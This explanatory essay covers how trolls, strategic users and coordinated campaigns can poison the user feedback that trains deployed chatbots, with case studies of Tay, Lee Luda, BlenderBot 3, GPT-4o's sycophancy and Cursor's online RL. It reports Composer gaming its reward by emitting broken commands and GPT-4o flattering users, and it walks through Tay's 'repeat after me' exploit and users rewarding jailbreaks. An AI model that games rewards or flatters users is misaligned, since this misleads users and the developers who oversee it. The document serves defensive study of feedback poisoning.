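# Trolls, strategic users and coordinated campaigns in the feedback that trains deployed AI systems

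## How user feedback reaches a model, and who gives it in bad faith

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on large amounts of text and then on examples of good and bad answers. Many developers continue training after release, partly on deployment feedback, which is the public's reactions to the system. These include a thumbs up or down under an answer, a complaint, a correction, or a programmer's decision to accept or reject a line of code. This feedback costs little and comes from the system's intended users.

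Anyone who cares to click can give feedback. Some users reward offensive answers for fun, some misreport their preferences to pull the model toward what they actually want, and some vote together through many accounts. Bad-faith feedback is feedback meant to make the system worse or to steer it, rather than to report what the user thinks. Once it enters the training data, it is called poisoned feedback. Developers would like to find and discount it, but some honest users also vote unlike everyone else, and a filter that catches attackers may catch those users too.

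### From a click to a changed model

The best-documented feedback button belongs to an old system, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States on a public web page in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons for each of the bot's messages. A thumbs down opened a list of reasons (off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, other). The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, which the user could answer in free text. A single complaint could therefore yield a vote, a category and a written correction. The correction gives the user more influence than the vote, because developers can use it directly as the text the model should have produced.

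Users give most feedback in the conversation itself, without clicking a rating button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this implicit feedback in logs of real conversations. They sorted it into praise and four signs of dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and says how to fix it, or asks for missing information. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' messages after the first contained feedback. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to mark each message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, it agreed with the human labels only 55% of the time. An automatic label can therefore be wrong even when the user is honest.

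According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs vote may send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. A troll who votes can therefore supply both the conversation and its rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, keeps the whole conversation for up to five years after a vote. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes bad-faith feedback harder to detect, because a trust score, a number that estimates how reliable a piece of feedback or its giver is, works best with a record of what the same person did before. Anthropic does not say whether it still links one person's votes through a pseudonym.

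Developers cannot use everything they store, so they select from it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta first filters the traffic for privacy and safety, then prunes near-identical prompts to remove redundancy. The pruning would probably also thin out a campaign that pasted one prompt thousands of times. Meta also adjusts the sample so that, for example, no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. Nie and colleagues list no cap on how much a single user may supply.

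The remaining feedback goes into preference tuning, which makes a model more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. The older of the two main methods starts with a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation and an answer and predicts how good people would find the answer. It is usually trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model grades them, and an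 algorithm shifts the chatbot's weights towards the better-graded answers, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started. The newer method, direct preference optimization, omits the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, with its own loss function.

Users who react with a heart or a thumb rate one answer without comparing it to another, so the reward model has to change a little. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the probability that an answer from Meta's assistant would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received one, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples drawn from its traffic. They counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, so most of the labels came from people who had expressed no opinion.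 They then combined the model with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on the judgments of expert annotators.

In a live test, the version with the greatest weight on hearts received 28% more of them. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, because people tend to give hearts to friendly farewells. So a reward model can spread a small voting habit to conversations the voters never saw, and it would do the same with a habit someone had planted. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial". They tried to filter out votes that worked against safety, but this helped little, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward. That is a reasonable defence against votes for dangerous answers, but it would do little against votes for a brand or a politician.

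Testing before release can miss faults that user feedback contributes to. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. The automated tests had looked good, and although some expert testers had felt that something was off, users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI does not attribute the problem to trolls. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect a fault that users' likes helped to produce, and it would work no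 better if some of those likes had been false.

### How far a vote can reach

People often say that a chatbot "learns from its users", and the phrase covers four different processes.

A model's weights do not change during a conversation. The user's earlier messages are part of the model's input for each new answer, so an insult or a false correction can affect all the answers that follow. The effect ends with the conversation and does not reach other users.

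Some systems also keep a memory for each user. BlenderBot 3 wrote short summaries of what users had said, such as "I have a black cat", and could look them up later. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users one setting for memory and a separate one for whether their data may improve its models. A user who fills this memory with nonsense spoils only their own later conversations, unless those conversations are then used for training.

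Periodic retraining changes the weights that all users share, so bad-faith feedback can affect everyone. Developers collect feedback for weeks or months, train on it in a batch, test the result and release it. Shuster and colleagues planned BlenderBot 3 this way and stressed that the model did not update while people talked to it. Meta went through 15 versions of its character model between January 2024 and September 2025, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The delay before each release gives developers time to look for strange patterns in the votes.

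Near-continuous training removes most of that time. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, practises it most openly. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. On average, showing a suggestion earns a positive reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when it estimates a lower chance. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for longer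 programming tasks. It reported a cycle of about five hours, which covers collecting users' reactions, updating the weights, running automatic tests and releasing the new version.

At that speed, poisoned feedback could reach every user of the model on the day someone submits it. The volume of data offers some protection, because each cycle draws on billions of tokens (word fragments) and a few accounts would have little effect. A fast cycle also lets developers correct mistakes quickly, if someone notices them.

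Cursor's approach is still unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained models with fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months. GitHub describes using a large reasoning model as the grader for Copilot's edit suggestions.

The companies have published very little about bad-faith feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain at some length how Composer learned to cheat its reward by deliberately producing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor at first discarded those examples instead of counting them as failures. They do not mention users who might cheat the reward. OpenAI and Anthropic tell their users that votes may go into training, but those policies do not explain how either company filters or weights the votes, or whether it considers who cast them. Nie and colleagues disclose more. They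 found user signals "inherently noisy despite extensive filtering" and made the preferences of trained annotators their main reward. They tried five user signals and kept two, a thumbs up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, which they used only to help select training examples. This smaller role for user feedback limits the influence of bad-faith and honest voters equally.

### Who contaminates the data

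A chatbot might collect feedback through a thumbs-up button under each answer. The people who put wrong labels into this data differ in what they want and in whether they act alone.

A troll gets the chatbot to produce a slur and presses thumbs up because it would be funny, or harmful, if the chatbot did so more often. A careless user reads only the first line of an answer and presses thumbs up, missing a wrong date. This user is not acting in bad faith or trying to change the model's behavior, but the label is still wrong. Helpers, who give feedback in good faith, sometimes make the same mistake.

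A strategic user has a real preference and misreports it. Suppose she likes answers of about 200 words, while most people's votes pull the model towards 400. Voting honestly moves the model slightly towards 200. She may move it further by pressing thumbs up only under 50-word answers, even though she finds them too short.

In a coordinated campaign, the members of a forum agree to press thumbs up under every answer that praises a certain phone. One person with three hundred false accounts, which computer security researchers call Sybil accounts, can do the same. Both look much the same to the developer, who sees many accounts casting the same vote.

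Whether users coordinate is independent of their motive, so a campaign may consist of trolls or of people with something to sell. Shuster and colleagues used "troll" for unengaged users as well as malicious ones, which is convenient for filtering but hides an important difference. Careless errors tend to scatter, so many of them cancel out when there are enough votes, while a campaign's votes all push in the same direction.

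Another user may sincerely prefer 50-word answers, a minority preference, and vote exactly as the strategic user does. Down-weighting, which reduces the influence of suspect feedback without deleting it, would discount both users' feedback equally if it were based only on votes.

### Provoking a bad answer and rewarding it

A user who talks a chatbot into writing something vile has not yet given feedback on it. The feedback is bad if the user then rewards the answer, with a thumbs up or with praise that a developer later collects. If the user presses thumbs down instead, the developer gets a useful example of what to avoid. Shuster and colleagues cite Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, as a case of adversarial users, but whether it is also a case of bad feedback depends on whether those users rewarded its answers or only provoked them.

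Real logs contain both acts, often close together. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the prompts before positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for answering improper requests. In one of their two datasets, which came from a site where people test and compare models, many of the praised prompts were jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The praise there served to keep the model answering. Such a user may care only about the next answer and never think about training, but if a developer uses praise as a reward, the effect on the model could be the same as that of a troll's vote.

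When both sides of a conversation play similar roles, as in a role-playing game, developers can train the model to imitate what the humans wrote. The users' own words then become training data, so abuse can enter that data without anyone voting on a response.

### Labels, and when one is correct

Four symbols describe a single piece of feedback: x is the text being judged, either a prompt with its answer or a single message; u is the user who judges it; y\* is the label that user gives, such as "thumbs up" or "safe"; and y is the correct label. The star marks the user's label here, although mathematicians often use it for the true value. If x contains a slur and u marks it safe, then y\* is "safe" and y is "unsafe".

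For slurs, false dates and code that fails to run, the correct label y is clear enough to work with, because almost any competent person who checked would give the same one. A developer can therefore pay experts to label a few hundred examples and compare users' labels with theirs. Outside material of this kind is a trusted anchor. For tone, length or warmth, there may be nothing to check against. One user wants jokes and another finds them tiresome, and people dispute whether tastes have a "correct" label at all. If a developer takes the majority's label as y in these cases, every unusual taste counts as an error.

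Even when a user's label y is clear, a mismatch with the correct label y\* shows that the label is wrong but not why the user gave it, because a troll's wrong label looks the same as a careless user's. Bad faith means giving a label that differs from what the user privately thinks. Developers can't observe that private opinion, so it has no symbol here.

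## Tay and later cases in which users were said to corrupt a chatbot

People who worry about hostile users usually cite Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. There is good evidence that Tay repeated what trolls said, but very little that it learned from them. The usual account is nevertheless that trolls taught it hatred. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), published four days after the launch, said that Tay at first only repeated what trolls said but before long had "learned" to offend without their help.

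### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft built Tay for entertainment and for research into what it called "conversational understanding". It wanted to reach Americans aged 18 to 24, and it made Tay talk like one of them, using slang and emojis and readily taking sides. Tay also told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on selfies (Neff and Nagy, 2016, *Talking to Bots*). Its developers had prepared it with public data and material from improvisational comedians. One of the developers told BuzzFeed on launch day that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it (Walker, 2016).

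Tay went live on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on the morning of 23 March. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He found that a thread about Tay began at 11:00 on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy trolling. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* puts the start of the thread at about 2 pm Eastern time, which matches Thomas's account if he was using Pacific time. It counts 315 replies. For almost six hours, members of the board goaded Tay more or less at random. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on /pol/.

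Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours, by which time it had denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already a target of online harassment. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) gives a total of more than 96,000 tweets. Neff and Nagy's figure of about 93,000 is from the end of April, after Microsoft had deleted many of the worst.

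A week later, on 30 March, Tay briefly came back. According to the Guardian's *Microsoft’s racist chatbot returns with drug-smoking Twitter meltdown* (2016), it tweeted about taking drugs in front of the police, then repeatedly sent the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" to its more than 210,000 followers. Know Your Meme reports that Tay posted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. Microsoft made the account private and said that it had accidentally switched Tay on during testing. Meyer (2016) wrote in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* that Tay appeared to be caught in a loop, talking to itself. This looks like an ordinary software fault, and nobody has blamed it on trolls.

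### What users dictated and what Tay composed

Tay's "repeat after me" command let users dictate its tweets. Davi Ottenheimer described the steps in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). A user tweeted the command, Tay replied that it would do its best, the user supplied a sentence and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last step, so people who saw the picture could not tell that Tay was copying. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was almost always behind the offensive ones. The Verge, which also searched the tweets, said more cautiously that copying explained "many" of the nastiest. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so readers cannot verify his "almost always".

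A dictated tweet is not evidence of learning, because a bot can post a user's words without any change to the model's weights. Thomas at first believed that the dictated phrases had also entered Tay's language system and reappeared in later conversations. He looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update to his post.

However, Tay composed some offensive tweets that no user had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found that exchange in Google's cache, with no command before it. In another example, from New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, a user asked "Did the Holocaust happen?" and Tay replied "It was made up". Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* attributed some of the racist tweets to repetition,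 "but by no means all". Thomas objected to similar claims in the outlet's earlier coverage because its pictures seemed to come from the trolls' own posts, and a troll could easily have cropped out the command.

The answers that users did not dictate could have come from the data Microsoft used before launch. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity traced one apparently witty reply to a tweet from a month earlier, which Tay had copied word for word. He argued that most of the replies that drew attention, clever or offensive, were near-copies of this kind, and that Tay may not have learned anything once it was online. He shows just a few examples and had no access to the system, so his explanation is only a plausible inference.

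Neff and Nagy describe Tay as a program that stored past conversations, searched them for situations like the present one and ranked the possible answers. Such a program will repeat hateful material if its store contains any. It would also be easy to corrupt if it added users' new messages to the store during the day, but Neff and Nagy do not establish that Tay did this. They assume that Tay learned from Twitter users, and say they did not aim to explain how it became antisocial.

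Tay's statements were also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now". If trolls had steadily trained it toward one view, one would expect its answers to drift in that direction. Mixed answers look more like the result of searching a mixed collection of old tweets, although partial learning might produce much the same pattern. A fair test would compare the answers Tay gave in the morning and late at night to neutral questions from users who had taken no part in the trolling. Clearly more hateful answers late at night would be evidence of learning, but the comparison would require Microsoft's complete logs.

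Trolls may still be able to corrupt a chatbot that does learn from each message. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot "went casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. The developer used his logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic person. Months later the bot was much better but still occasionally made racist remarks. This is an unverified anecdote from an internet forum, but it describes what most people think happened to Tay.

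### What Microsoft disclosed

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised two days after the launch. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), he wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Lee did not name the vulnerability or mention the "repeat after me" command, which is the obvious candidate. He also did not say whether Tay's weights or its stored conversations changed while it was online, how many accounts took part in the attack, or how many of the offensive tweets users had dictated. Microsoft's shorter statements to the press suggest different causes. In one, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed users who had set out to abuse Tay's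 "commenting skills". This fits the repeat command, and perhaps also Tay's comments on pictures, which people used to draw out remarks about Hitler. In another, printed by The Verge, Microsoft said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The second statement is the best support for the usual story, but it could as easily be a general description of the project as a finding about what went wrong that day.

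Thomas guessed that the command was a leftover rule from early development, perhaps from an open-source chatbot library called ALICE, and that proper quality control would have removed it. Ottenheimer called this scientific proof, though Thomas himself was more careful and listed what he had not seen, including the code and test results.

Microsoft's word "coordinated" is fair in that people on a message board shared a trick and then its results. But none of these accounts describes users rating Tay's answers, or Microsoft training Tay on ratings. Tay is therefore mainly a case of provocation, much of it through a command that let users write the answer themselves. Users' messages may also have become training data, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

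Microsoft had reason to expect Tay to do better, because XiaoIce, its earlier Chinese chatbot built on the same technology, had been popular for some time. Lee put XiaoIce's audience at about 40 million people, while Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. Its replies included jokes, changes of opinion and sympathy for people with broken hearts, apparently without causing a scandal like Tay's. Neff and Nagy attribute the difference partly to Chinese social networks being less public and to Twitter's existing culture of pranks and harassment.

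XiaoIce talked to millions of people without becoming hateful, which counts against the broadest lesson drawn from Tay, that such exposure is enough to make a chatbot hateful. But the comparison cannot show what protected XiaoIce, because the two bots differed in language, audience and platform, and Microsoft did not say whether XiaoIce, like Tay, would repeat anything on request.

### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

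Critics held that the abuse was foreseeable, whatever the mechanism. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, use the term "learning software" for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Developers cannot know how such a program will behave after release, so the three argue that developers should expect unpleasant surprises and carry "an additional burden of care". In their view, Microsoft should have begun with volunteers in a controlled setting, under a review board like those that oversee university experiments on people.

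They also consider the defence that Microsoft shut Tay down quickly. They reply that it is unclear whether the company was reacting to the tweets or to the public outcry. If staff had monitored the output closely enough to stop offensive tweets before anyone saw them, the trolls would have had no audience and might have concluded that Tay was immune. At 100 tweets a minute, this would have required either a great many reviewers or a much slower bot, which seems reasonable to ask for on the first day of an experiment.

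One of their suggestions resembles a trust score. They write that Tay could not judge the credibility of the people who manipulated it, and that it might have avoided being "taught" objectionable speech if it could. This assumes that Tay adopted its users' rhetoric, which is doubtful. To stop users from dictating Tay's words, Microsoft could simply have removed the command that let them do so, which would have been more direct than scoring each user.

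Their main point does not depend on that assumption. It was easy to predict what Twitter users would do with a bot that published whatever they typed. Several designers said so at the time, and Neff and Nagy quote one who called the choice of Twitter, with its history of harassment, "a large oversight on Microsoft's part".

In Microsoft's defence, it had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay. Thomas found what looked like a scripted reply about Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn, so someone at the company had considered trolls. Microsoft ended the experiment within a day, and Lee took "full responsibility" in the same paragraph where he blamed the attackers. Bryson (2016) wrote in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that the company "certainly should have known better", since the state of the art was already higher, but gave it credit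 for owning the mistake. The criticism still seems right insofar as the repeat command was at fault, because closing that hole would have taken very little work.

### Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3

Commentators have compared several later chatbots with Tay. One was Lee Luda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released it in December 2020 and suspended it about three weeks later, in January 2021. Some users had traded tips for steering the chatbot into sexual talk, and it had made hateful remarks about groups including lesbians and disabled people.

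The remarks probably came from Scatter Lab's own data. The company had built Luda from private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, which analysed conversations between couples. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, fined the company in April 2021 for its handling of those messages. According to the regulator, Luda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Users could provoke Luda into producing a hateful sentence only if that collection already contained it, so the case involves training data and provocation within a conversation rather than bad-faith feedback.

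Within days of the launch of Meta's BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, reporters and other users published conversations in which it claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and criticised Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes cannot have caused the remarks, because Meta was saving the votes to train later models. The bot could draw on its training data, the results of its own web searches and whatever the user had just typed. A troll who pressed thumbs up under an antisemitic answer in the first week was leaving a false label for some later model, but the answer was already a fault in the current one.

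Tay, Luda and BlenderBot 3, the usual examples of users corrupting a chatbot, are not documented cases of corruption through users' votes. Researchers have corrupted models with false votes in the laboratory, but companies publish so little that it is harder to say whether anyone has done so to a public system.

### A model spoiled by honest votes

User feedback probably did help make GPT-4o worse in April 2025, when an update made the model flatter users. This can be explained without trolls. OpenAI published two slightly different explanations.

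The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. In it, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result. The post treats thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models.

The second post, three days later, is more specific. It presents the additional reward signal from votes as new in this update and lists it alongside changes to memory and fresher data. The two posts are compatible if OpenAI had used votes before in some other way. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, and it called its account of their combined effect an "early assessment". It did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the votes from that of the other changes, so nobody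 outside the company can say how much of the flattery the votes caused.

Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that 1,000 people show ChatGPT a weak business plan and get a frank answer, and 40 of them press thumbs up. Another 1,000 get a flattering answer to the same plan, and 60 press thumbs up. Everyone who votes is sincere, and those who later lose money on the plan do not go back and change their votes. A reward model trained on these votes will predict a 4% chance of a thumbs up for the frank answer and 6% for the flattering one, so preference tuning will push the chatbot towards flattery.

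Each vote accurately records how the user felt about the answer at the time, but OpenAI wanted to know whether the answer was good. The two can be very different when the answer offers praise or advice. More votes would not help, because most people like praise, so the errors do not cancel out.

A trust score that checks each user against the others would probably have missed this, because the voters were ordinary users who agreed with one another and would have been rated reliable. It might even have given low scores to the few who disliked the flattery, since their votes were unusual. A trusted anchor could have done better, and OpenAI had something close to one in its expert testers. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the testers were told to look at tone and style but not explicitly told to look for sycophancy.

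In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects feedback and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with answers that please at first and disappoint later. A troll would also find it harder to fake months of satisfied use than a single click. The change would help less with users who keep enjoying the flattery.

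## What one public deployment recorded

The best public evidence on how hostile users vote comes from BlenderBot 3, because Meta released its users' conversations together with their votes. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They analysed 227,637 of the conversations, from the launch on 5 August 2022 to 17 November, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The chatbot was weak by later standards, and its users had agreed to share what they wrote. About 31% of users voted at least once. They liked 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked 2.2%.

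### How Meta sorted the conversations

The researchers could not observe anyone's intentions, so they sorted conversations by how offensive they were. The bot already had a safety classifier, a program that flags inappropriate messages. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. They write in their summary that about 30% of users were adversarial, but their table counts conversations and messages, not people. In the table, adversarial conversations make up 26% of all conversations and contain 29% of the messages that users wrote.

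Xu and colleagues call the split "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 5% to 2% raises the adversarial share to 42% of conversations, and lowering it to 1% raises the share to 47%. The average conversation had 23 messages, counting both sides, so even at 5%, two flags were enough to classify a conversation of that length as adversarial. One flag was enough for a conversation of fewer than 20 messages.

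Such a rule can easily misclassify honest users. Someone who describes being abused, or asks what the Nazis believed, could set off the classifier. So could a volunteer who provokes offensive answers to report them. A troll who chats politely and presses thumbs up under every false answer would still count as standard.

The classifier also made mistakes. On a scale where 100 means it catches every unsafe message and raises no false alarms, it scored 51 on data from the deployment and between 80 and 94 on older test sets. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the bot had used this classifier to block unsafe answers, so the unsafe answers that remained were the ones it had missed.

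The rule did pick out ruder users. Crowdworkers, people who label text online for pay, judged 23% of users' messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in standard ones. But a rude user can still vote honestly, for example by pressing thumbs down on an answer because it makes no sense.

Publicity probably raised the adversarial share. Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial with people who came to the bot through advertisements, and they were much less hostile. After the press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Meta and its chief executive. In an earlier Meta project, a role-playing game called LIGHT, users scored points for playing a character well, and most behaved. Because the 26% figure comes from one website in one autumn of heavy publicity, other chatbots could have a much lower or higher rate.

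### How good the votes were

Xu and colleagues checked the votes by having crowdworkers judge nearly 16,000 of the bot's answers, some with votes and some without. Three workers judged each answer good or bad, and the table gives the percentage that at least two of them judged good.

| User's reaction to the answer | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
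| No vote | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Disliked as "other" | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Disliked as "nonsensical" | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked as "inappropriate" | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Disliked as "off topic" | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

In adversarial conversations, the answers users liked were slightly better than the ones they left unrated (80.9% were good, against 76.6%). The liked answers would have been worse if these users had mostly rewarded bad ones, and the researchers conclude that much of this feedback was genuine. The evidence is thin because, judging from the averages, only about 550 of the liked answers in the sample came from adversarial conversations, which gives the 4.3-point gap a margin of error of almost four points.

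The table's weaker signal in adversarial conversations could come from a few trolls, many careless users, or a mixture of the two. In standard conversations, 15.2% of unrated answers were bad, compared with 8.3% of liked ones. If honest likes were equally selective in adversarial conversations, about 87% of the liked answers there would have been good. Trolls who liked only bad answers could lower this to 81% by casting about 7% of the likes. Users who clicked at random would have to cast about 60% of the likes to have the same effect.

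Roughly two-thirds of the likes for bad answers came from standard conversations. Crowdworkers judged a smaller share of liked answers to be bad in these conversations than in adversarial ones, but standard conversations supplied about 81% of all likes. A developer who discarded every adversarial conversation would have kept most of the likes for bad answers and lost many likes for good ones.

The complaints appear less accurate than the likes. Crowdworkers judged almost half of the answers that users had flagged as inappropriate to be good. But the flags were still informative, because these answers were about three times as likely to be bad as unrated ones. In adversarial conversations, the crowdworkers rejected more of the "inappropriate" flags, which could mean that some were malicious. They accepted more of the "off topic" and "nonsensical" flags, partly because the bot gave more bad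 answers in those conversations.

A user who disagrees with crowdworkers is not necessarily malicious. Crowdworkers have to guess what the user meant by a question. A believer may sincerely flag a joke about his religion that three strangers find harmless. Three people are also a small sample of public taste. If 30% of people enjoy a kind of joke, a majority of three randomly chosen workers will reject it 78% of the time, so most sincere likes for it will look like errors.

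Users in adversarial conversations also voted less often. They rated 3.1% of the bot's messages, compared with 5.0% in standard conversations, and the gap was larger for likes than for dislikes. They flagged about 0.1% of its messages as inappropriate, the same as other users, although crowdworkers found inappropriate answers four times as common in their conversations. Perhaps people who had tried to get an offensive answer saw no reason to report it. Their lower voting rate limits their influence on training, since adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's messages but only about a fifth of the votes.

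### From the votes to BlenderBot 3x

Meta used the data to train a new version of the bot, BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the raw votes to classify answers as good or bad, and its labels matched those of crowdworkers on 80.7% of test answers. They then tried to remove noisy and hostile voters with a method that Meta researchers had tested on a sample from the same deployment. They trained a model on part of the votes, used it to predict the rest, and dropped the votes of any user whose votes differed from the predictions too often. This raised the match with crowdworkers to 82.0%.

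The 1.3-point gain is small, and the researchers report no repeated runs, so some of it may be due to chance. The test also favours users with ordinary tastes, because it includes only answers on which all three crowdworkers agreed. Dropping a user with unusual tastes could improve the score even if all of that user's votes were sincere.

Paying for labels helped much more. A reward model trained only on Meta's roughly 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes raised that to 89.2%. In a comparison on separate data, fewer than 2,000 paid labels gave 82.5%, while about 80,000 public votes gave 80.7%. Crowdworkers' labels would probably do well on a test that other crowdworkers had marked. Still, a developer with a limited budget might gain more from buying a few thousand labels as a trusted reference than from cleaning the votes.

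The researchers next used reward models to label the bot's past answers, including those nobody had rated. They trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 to produce more answers like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. They used Cringe loss for the bad answers, a method that makes each word in the answer less likely than an alternative the model might have chosen.

The researchers compared several ways of using the data, judging the results with their main reward model. The original small model gave good answers 83.3% of the time. Training directly on users' votes raised this to 85.1%. Labelling all the answers with a reward model trained only on votes raised it to 89.5%, and labelling them with the main reward model, which was also trained on data from crowdworkers and safety data, raised it to 90.4%. Training the bot to imitate its users' messages lowered the score to 79.0%, which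 is unsurprising given how many of those messages were abusive.

These scores are partly circular, because the main reward model selected the training examples for the best version and then scored it. The researchers therefore also measured how closely the bot's answers overlapped with answers written by experts. By that measure, training directly on votes made the bot slightly worse, while training on the main reward model's labels still improved it.

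Training on the main reward model's labels improved answers on average, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the answers labelled good were unsafe. They solved the problem by training the bot to give polite refusals in unsafe conversations and to avoid them in harmless ones, so that it would not refuse everything. More than 99% of its replies were then safe. In their later work on Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues also had to rely on a separate safety measure.

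For the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, Meta repeated the training for three rounds and added a stricter filter, which discarded supposedly good examples from users whose conversations contained unsafe examples. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new bot's answers good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. On the public website, users liked 3.5% of the new bot's messages and 2.1% of the old one's. Dislikes fell only slightly, from 1.6% to 1.4%.

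The design does not isolate the effect of filtering. BlenderBot 3x also benefited from paid labels, a new training method, an updated safety classifier and rules that caught repeated phrases and missing punctuation. Meta did not report results for a version trained the same way with the hostile users left in. A fair test would compare the filtered version with one trained after removing the same number of users at random. The crowdworkers' comparison also covered only conversations that were safe up to that point, so it is weak evidence about how the new bot behaved with trolls.

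### When a reply counts as approval

Developers who ignore the feedback buttons can still end up learning from hostile users. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used people's next messages in the BlenderBot data instead of their votes. They trained separate classifiers to predict whether an answer would get any reply, a long reply, or a positive or joyful one. The bot then wrote 20 candidate answers, and the researchers picked the one with the highest predicted score.

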